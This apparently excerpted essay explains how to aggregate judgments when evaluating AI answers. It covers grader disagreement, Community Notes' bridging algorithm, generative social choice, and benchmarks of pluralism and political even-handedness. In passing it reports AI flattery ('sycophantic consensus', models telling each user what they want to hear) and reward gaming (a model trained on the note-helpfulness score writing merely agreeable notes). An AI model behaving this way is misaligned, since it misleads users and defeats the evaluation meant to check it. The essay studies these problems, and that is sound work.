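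- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of such personal judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on people's judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The three graders show why. "Urgent enough", "clear enough" and "not both" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies "urgent enough", a claim the group did not accept.

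A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. List and Pettit discuss four practical ways to do so.

- *Convergence.* Discussion may narrow the range of views. If an odd number of graders can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the "yes" answers are at one end, the majority always agrees with the middle grader and is therefore consistent.
- *Authority.* One person decides, at least when a contradiction arises.
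- *Priority.* The group votes on some questions and derives the rest.
- *Special support.* The group gives no verdict on questions without a large enough majority. For *k* questions, requiring support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group rules out contradictions. Here *k* is 3, counting the overall verdict, so all three graders would have to agree, and they would reach no verdict on any of the questions.

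A developer who uses several graders with a rubric is already choosing among these, perhaps without noticing. If the developer takes the majority on each criterion and then applies the pass mark, the criteria have priority and the reply passes. If each grader applies the whole rubric and the developer then takes the majority verdict, the conclusion has priority and the reply fails. Averaging the points gives the same result in either order, which is 1.33 out of 2 at one point per criterion. But an average gives no group judgment on whether the reply is urgent enough, and somebody still has to set a pass mark.

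The same applies to any protocol that splits a question into connected parts and puts them to people with different standards. The earlier protocol, which put two questions about exam rules to random people at the school, could combine two answers even if nobody there agreed with both. To guard against this, the designer can also ask people about the whole answer, and decide beforehand which result counts if the verdicts on the whole and the parts conflict.

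### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as *bridging*. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues developed the algorithm at Twitter and describe it in *Birdwatch* (2022). An earlier rule selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large or well-organised group could get its own notes selected. The platform introduced bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

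The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, where 1 is "helpful" and 0 is "not helpful":

predicted rating = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and *iᵤ* is the user's leniency. The *factors* *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. The predicted rating rises if both factors have the same sign. The *note intercept*, *iₙ*, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and it determines whether X displays the note.

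Suppose 90 users with a factor of +1 rate a note helpful and 10 users with a factor of −1 rate it unhelpful. The old rule would select this note. If μ is 0.5 and leniency is 0, the model can match every rating with *fₙ* = 0.5 and *iₙ* = 0, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. The note's intercept is 0 because its support comes entirely from one side. If all 100 users had rated it helpful, the intercept would be about 0.5.

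The algorithm chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty matters when only one side has rated a note. If only the first 90 users had rated this one, *iₙ* and *fₙ* would have to add up to about 0.5. The penalty would be smallest with *fₙ* five times as large as *iₙ*, so the intercept would be about 0.08.

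In the 2022 version, a note needed at least five ratings and an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and one in between remained under "needs more ratings". The algorithm also excluded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then repeated the calculation. X has since added more models and checks.

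Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the selected notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by baseline methods, and Democrats about three. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the 41% may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. In a live experiment, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

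These are good results for a system meant to persuade people across party lines. They are weaker evidence that the notes are true, because a convincing false note could also reduce agreement with a tweet. Raters may not be looking for corrections, either. Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the US with Community Notes. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that Meta's notes during the 2026 midterm elections weren't always fact checks.

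### Consensus that comes late or never

Bridging gives up completeness, in List and Pettit's sense, and most notes never get a positive verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes written up to 2024. X displayed only 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once displayed, a note drew many new ratings. Users who usually agreed with its author tended to support it and those who usually disagreed tended to rate it down, so displaying a note could itself break the consensus. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health notes never left "needs more ratings". *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

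Successful notes can also arrive too late, after many people have read and shared the post. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), notes that succeeded took a median of 6.2 hours to reach helpful status, and the median post waited 15.3 hours for its first helpful note. The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false election claims before the 2026 midterms and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them. This figure depends on NewsGuard's own standard for what is false.

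Verdicts are rarest on the most divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. This is partly intended, since the rule exists to hold back notes that only one side likes. But a reader who sees no note can't tell whether the post is accurate, raters disagreed or too few raters looked at it. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published fewer of them. The gap in publication disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings.

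Andreou and Sirivianos also question the use of a single scale for viewpoints. Using 212.9 million ratings, they fitted the model with two factors per person and per note. In a separate test, the second factor improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added very little. They interpret the first factor as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second factor and 11.7% of those most divisive. Some of the unpublished notes may simply be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what X should do, because requiring agreement on both scales would make the rule stricter, and accepting agreement on either one would make it looser.

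Of the other researchers they cite, some found in simulations that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear, and others argued that a consensus rule pressures minority raters to conform. That pressure is plausible because the filter excludes people who often disagree with the provisional results. AI systems now write notes too, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures the helpfulness of those notes by the note intercept. If a developer used that score as a reward, a model might learn to write whatever both sides find agreeable, whether or not it corrects the post.

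### A list of statements that represents everyone

Community Notes looks for one note that different sides accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, which may contradict each other, so that each part of a population finds its view on the list. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, ordinarily assumes a fixed set of options, but here a language model can write new ones.

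Their guarantee is *balanced justified representation*. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The process must be able to assign 20 people to each statement so that no group of 20 or more has a shared complaint. A group has such a complaint if, for some rating level, all its members would rate the same alternative statement at or above that level, but all rate their assigned statements below it.

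The process uses two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* predicts how highly one person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* looks for the statement that a required number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. In this example, the process looks for the statement that 20 people would rate most highly, adds it to the list, removes the 20 remaining people who like it most, and repeats until it has five statements. Fish and colleagues prove that the process meets the guarantee if every query returns a perfect answer.

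A language model can read only a limited amount of text, so everyone's opinions may not fit in one query. If each generative query could cover at most 16 of the 100 people, no process could guarantee representation, however many queries it made. Larger queries can still require an exponential number of attempts. The proofs use artificial cases in which huge numbers of small groups each have their own favourite statement. If opinions have a simpler structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the population size.

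In the pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and GPT-4o answered the queries. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The final list had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against abortion, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

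A list that GPT-4o wrote in one step did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The more elaborate process improved the ratings only modestly, though it also comes with a theoretical guarantee. Fish and colleagues could not confirm that their list met the guarantee for these people, because that would mean considering every possible statement. Instead, they checked each list for complaints using the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint had five members for their list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of 20.

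A violation, by contrast, can be shown with one statement and 20 people who would all have preferred it in the required way. Fish and colleagues suggest checking for violations this way in important decisions. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as the proposed list, and the organisers would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation. This check uses people's own votes, so it doesn't depend on the model's predictions of what they think.

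Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the original paper, extended the guarantee to imperfect queries and to lists with a limited total length. The guarantee weakens as the errors in the queries grow. Their system did better than four simpler methods on four sets of opinions, taken from drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements. They also require the assignment to be balanced, because if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a list that gives both equal space would be misleading. In that case, nine-tenths of the space must go to the majority opinion.

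*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. These guarantees don't cover whether the statements are true. Suppose 40 of the 100 people share a false belief and give high ratings only to statements that express it. Under the guarantee, at least two of the five statements must then express that belief. Similarly, a fair summary of drug reviews may include the claim that a drug cured people. The guarantee would mean that the summary reflects how common that belief is among reviewers, not that the drug works.

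### One verdict per standard

The school can also leave the three standards separate and publish a verdict for each. Writing a timetable as the slots of exams A, B, C and D in order, the results look like this:

| Staff | Students | Parents | Timetables | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | Accept | 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Accept | Reject | Reject | 2 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Reject | Accept | Accept | 12 | 1, 2, 3, 1 |
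| Reject | Accept | Reject | 6 | 1, 2, 1, 3 |

A checker can test every entry, so soundness and completeness apply in the usual way. The doctrinal paradox doesn't arise, because nobody attributes a judgment to the school as a whole.

Separate verdicts can also narrow the choice. The timetable 1, 2, 1, 2 satisfies everyone whom 1, 3, 1, 3 satisfies, and the parents too. If only these three standards matter, the school can, without weighing one group against another, discard the eight timetables that the parents reject. It must still choose between the staff and the students, because the table shows that no timetable satisfies both.

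Each verdict should name a dated, written rule instead of a group of people. If students disagree, the verdict "acceptable to students" would hide another majority vote, a problem that "uses all three slots" avoids. A medical answer could have separate verdicts under two countries' guidelines, with the sentence on which they differ marked. For open-ended questions, some systems consult several language models, each representing a community. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that a fixed list of communities can't adapt to every question people ask.

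This approach works best when different people can receive different outputs, or when a reader only wants to know how an answer does by various standards. But training a model usually requires a single reward. If a developer sets each timetable's reward to the share of groups that accept it, the parents' 16 timetables earn 2/3 and the other eight earn 1/3. The model will then learn to satisfy the parents, as it would under majority rule.

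### Who chooses the groups, the rule and the veto

The school's majority verdict changes if somebody redraws the groups, even when nobody changes their mind. If teachers and office staff get a vote each, and both hold the staff's standard, a majority needs three of the four votes. Only the four timetables that suit both the staff and the parents get three. If the students split into two groups instead, the majority accepts the 12 timetables that suit both the students and the parents.

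Each group could also argue for a reasonable rule that favours it. The parents do best under one vote per group. Students probably outnumber everyone else, so one vote per person would select their 18 timetables. The staff could ask for a veto because they have to run the exams. Requiring a majority that includes the staff would leave only four timetables, all with a free slot.

The designers of the working systems made most of these choices. Wojcik and colleagues set the 0.40 threshold for Community Notes. The raters are volunteers, and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Fish and colleagues selected participants for the abortion pilot to reflect the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. A sample balanced by religion might have produced a different list.

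Giving every group a fixed veto can block everything, as requiring unanimity does here. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) favour a veto in proportion to a group's size. They criticise the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts a shared statement for a group, because its voting rule lets a slight majority override a minority. Under their *proportional veto core*, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. A small group can therefore block only the statements it likes least, and some statement always survives, at least if the rule allows an arbitrarily small tolerance.

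Suppose each of the school's three groups has a third of the people and distinguishes only between timetables it accepts and those it rejects. A group can then block a timetable if it prefers more than two-thirds of the alternatives to it. The students accept 18 of the 24 timetables, or 75%, so they can block every two-slot timetable. The staff accept 25% and the parents exactly two-thirds, so neither group can block anything. No combination of groups can block any more timetables, so the 18 that the students accept remain.

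This calculation counts all 24 timetables equally. Nobody can list every possible text, so for text outputs Chooi and colleagues weight each one by how often a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce it. They warn that this source has to be broadly acceptable to the people voting. If the school used a model that proposed two-slot timetables 80% of the time, the staff would prefer 80% of the alternatives to any three-slot timetable and could block every three-slot timetable, while the students could no longer block anything. Only the staff's six timetables would remain, so whoever chose the model would decide which group held the veto.

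## Evaluating whether an answer represents a range of views

A chatbot doesn't always have to give a single verdict, because one answer can describe several views and leave the choice to the reader. To test whether it does this well, someone has to define success. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.
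- A *steerable* model faithfully reflects whichever view, value or group the user chooses.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Suppose people at the school ask a chatbot how to arrange exams. In a survey, 50% want exams to finish early so that marking can start, 30% want them spread out so that students can rest, and 20% want to replace some with coursework. Each of these three models meets one target and fails the other two:

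| What the model does | Covers the views | Follows a chosen view | Matches the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains all three views, whatever the user asks for | Yes | No | No |
| Argues for the view the user names, or for finishing early if the user names none | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for one view at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% | No | No | Yes |

The first would help an undecided parent, the second a student preparing for a debate, and the third a researcher testing a survey. Training can move a model from one target towards another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a raw language model to be an assistant made its answers longer, with each one combining material that the raw model would have spread over several answers.

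### Covering the reasonable views

A test of coverage needs a list of the views people hold and a way to tell whether an answer includes them. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used a ready-made list of values for each situation and had a language model check how many of them appeared in an answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people instead. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the US population, who each answered three of the questions.

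For each question, participants wrote their own view and voted on other people's statements. They also read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their view. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover.

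The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it gave only 0.69. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score differently.

This score gives every viewpoint equal weight. On gun control, participants formed six groups. An answer that represented only the group in favour of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a weighted score, the share of participants whose viewpoint the answer represents, which here would be about 0.66. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that represents only the largest group on each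 question.

The two scores can differ widely. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoints, but 7% of participants held one of Claude's four and 86% held one of Llama's. About 60 people answered each question, so each of Claude's four viewpoints had only about one holder. The unweighted score gives a viewpoint with one holder the same weight as a viewpoint held by most participants, so it depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide opinion.

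Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute for the human raters because repeating the study for every new model would be expensive. They gave it a participant's written view and ratings of other answers, and it predicted the missing rating. Its average error was 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging that person's other ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated results, but each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models. When all eight are ranked by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The human scores were close together, so small errors could easily change the order, and a developer shouldn't use this method to choose between similar models.

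A model can also raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. OvertonBench's participants rate only how well an answer represents their own view, so they need not mark it down for including views that no one holds. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend also measuring *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An answer that lists ten ways to arrange exams, including the three that people at the school support, has 100% coverage but only 30% validity.

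Changing the judge's question can also change what the score means. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to give several perspectives in one answer, then tested them on the OvertonBench questions with a modified judge. The original judge estimated how well an answer would represent a particular person, but the modified one checked whether the answer included that person's perspective. A single sentence on coursework might be enough for the modified judge but leave a supporter of coursework feeling ignored, so scores from the two judges are not comparable.

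### Following a chosen view

Testing steerability requires evidence about the view the user asked for. If the user names an ethical theory, a judge can check whether the answer follows from it. If the user names a group, the researcher needs that group's own answers. OpinionQA, a dataset used in *Modular Pluralism*, contains US survey responses along with details such as each respondent's education and political party. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, which let them compare demographic groups.

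When a user's instruction names a group, a model may change its answers a lot without getting closer to what the group thinks. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after the instruction. One common measure of distance, *total variation*, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match.

Suppose 30% of the students want exams to finish early, 60% want them spread out and 10% want coursework. Without instructions, the model gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its distance from the students is 30 percentage points. When told to answer as a student, it always answers that exams should be spread out. That answer is typical of students, but the distance rises to 40 points because the model never gives the answers preferred by the other 40%. A test that only checked whether the answers had moved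 in the expected direction would count this stereotype as an improvement.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, since a faithful model's answers to those should hardly change from group to group. The target is also uncertain when few members of a group are surveyed. If only 50 students answered the survey, the true share who favor spreading exams out could be 14 points above or below the measured 60%.

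### Matching a population

Researchers test distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with survey responses. GlobalOpinionQA draws on the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. The version used in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 multiple-choice questions and 28,763 country-question pairs. Each pair includes the share of people in that country who chose each option. A subset called VITAL has 1,676 pairs on health and the environment.

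Open-ended writing has no fixed options to count, so *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) sorts book reviews by the combination of topics they raise. It then measures how many of these combinations a model's reviews include and how closely their frequencies match those in human reviews.

A low average distance can hide serious errors. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model chooses them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 10 points, the same as for a model that chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. But the first model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose. In another example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%, but is wrong by 60 points about each group.

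The result also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's answers. The probabilities a model assigns to the options can differ from how often it chooses each one when asked repeatedly, and both can differ from the percentages it states when asked to estimate public opinion.

A model can even match a population perfectly by telling people what they want to hear. If it agrees with everyone at the school, 50% of its answers will favour finishing early, 30% spreading out and 20% coursework, but nobody will hear a view other than their own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call this *sycophantic consensus*. They argue that a fair test has to examine the answers individual users receive as well as the overall totals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* provides some evidence that this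 happens. It compared models' answers with the claims people made in online discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of these claims when the model knew what the user believed.

### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies have their own tests of balance, mostly about US politics, and a commercial reason to do well on them. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

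OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
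- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

On OpenAI's measure of political bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at most 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions affected the answers most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's real answers had nothing to do with politics.

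These scores measure bias by OpenAI's own standard. The company developed the grading instructions using model answers it wrote to illustrate its rules for ChatGPT, and even those answers didn't score 0. Under these rules, it is a fault for an assistant to explain both sides fairly and then give its own opinion, although some users might prefer that to an assistant that hides its opinion.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposing sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assesses whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model being tested refuses to help.

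Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. But Opus 4.1, which had the highest reported rate of acknowledging opposing views, did so in only 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Two equally good one-sided essays count as even-handed, though neither gives its reader a range of views. The test therefore comes closer to measuring steerability than coverage, but it measures steerability incompletely because it compares the essays with each other and not with what supporters of either party believe.

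Anthropic ran its own models with instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them, so the comparison may favour Claude. GPT-5, acting as a second grader, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. The two models could still share mistakes, despite their higher agreement. Some of their disagreements came from different standards for balance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap was largest for Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was neutral and seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

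Later Claude models have similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so the measure can no longer show much improvement. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views, and reported that Sonnet 5 performed much like earlier models on bias.

Other researchers ask people to judge political slant, but a bland answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these judgments with their own coverage scores for the seven models and 15 questions that the studies shared. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage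 and neutrality, though with only seven models this could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions, and users in the Stanford study rated it the second most slanted.

### Deciding which views are reasonable

Each of these tests requires someone to decide which views the answer should include. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. They call it *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it.

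Under the second part of this definition, a popular but false belief can count as reasonable. If a fifth of parents at the school believed that the measles vaccine causes autism, they could count as a significant swath, even though large studies have found no link. An answer that presented this belief as one of two reasonable views would give a *false balance* by suggesting that the evidence is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger. They allow additional restrictions on what counts as reasonable, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has.

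Reporting popularity and evidence separately would help. The chatbot could say that a fifth of the parents believe in the link and that large studies have not found one. It could then cover the real disagreement about whether the school should require vaccination.

The companies' tests leave this decision partly to the grader. OpenAI's grader penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate views, so it has to judge which views are legitimate. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, and to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. But none of the three criteria in its paired test measures accuracy, and the even-handedness criterion includes whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. If one side of a factual dispute has much better evidence, a pair of answers that honestly reflects the difference could lose points.

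Models also make the opposite mistake and present disputed facts as settled. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 factual claims that Wikidata, a public database, records as disputed. The answer in each case depends on which authorities a reader recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting the models reason before answering did more harm than good. A rule against false balance should therefore allow for factual questions that have more than one answer.

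### Reporting more than one standard

If people disagree about what a good answer is, the evaluation can show that disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues score whether a model changes its position because of a new argument or only because the user insists. They suggest that the evaluation standard may itself need to be pluralistic, because people disagree about which changes are "principled".

This could mean publishing a score for each standard, like the separate verdicts on the school's timetables. OvertonBench already does this on a small scale. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest score of the eight models when every viewpoint counted equally, but the second-lowest when larger groups counted for more. Readers can use the first score if they care about rare views, or the second if they care about how many people feel represented.

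Wu and Bodhwani's survey of research up to 14 October 2026 shows how little work has compared different groups' ideas of what is reasonable. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 stated both a target and a group of people clearly enough to classify. The table shows how many of these addressed each combination of target and group, and some papers appear more than once.

| Target | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
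|---|---|---|---|
| Covering reasonable views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a chosen view | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Matching a distribution | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Matching the opinions of countries is the most common combination, probably because international surveys supply the data. Coverage is the least studied target, with four entries out of 38, and none of them uses the standards of a particular country or subgroup. These counts depend on strict inclusion rules, so studies of the missing combinations may exist.

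Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark in which researchers would put the same question to several well-sampled groups and record which views each group holds and which it considers reasonable. At a school, for example, students might consider coursework a reasonable alternative to exams while staff did not. An answer that omitted only coursework would then cover every reasonable view by the staff's standard but not by the students'. A group could still consider a popular mistake reasonable, so researchers would need to check the evidence for each view separately.

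### Concerns that fit no category

All of this assumes that the test's categories include what people care about. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that they often don't. For example, a student who uses a wheelchair may care more about being able to get into the exam hall than about when exams take place. A survey that offers only "finish early", "spread out" and "coursework" can't record this concern, so a chatbot could match the survey results perfectly and never mention it.

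Mushkani describes *ontological flattening*, in which a system turns a concept with several disputed meanings into a fixed category, hides the disagreement and gives the people affected no way to challenge the category. One of Mushkani's own projects shows how this can happen even after wide consultation. Thirty community organisations took part in a project on images of inclusive public spaces over two years. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of images by these criteria, and the project combined their judgments by majority vote to produce training data.

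The trained model's images were more popular than the original model's, but people often had no preference between them. A neutral vote might mean that the two images were equally good, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that the better choice depended on who would use the space. A training method that needs a winner for each pair loses these distinctions. Mushkani uses the project only to illustrate the mechanism, and it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

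Mushkani distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, where a system produces varied answers, from *procedural pluralism*, where the people affected have authority over its categories, evidence and evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for outside views. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and organisations across the political spectrum, and Anthropic is working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle free expression. By Mushkani's definition, this consultation counts as procedural pluralism only if the people consulted can change the evaluation.

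Any test needs categories, and Mushkani still accepts them when their scope is limited, the reasons for them are documented, dissent is recorded and people can appeal for a change. The school could do much of this by adding an "other" option to its survey, publishing what people write there and letting them propose new options for the next round.
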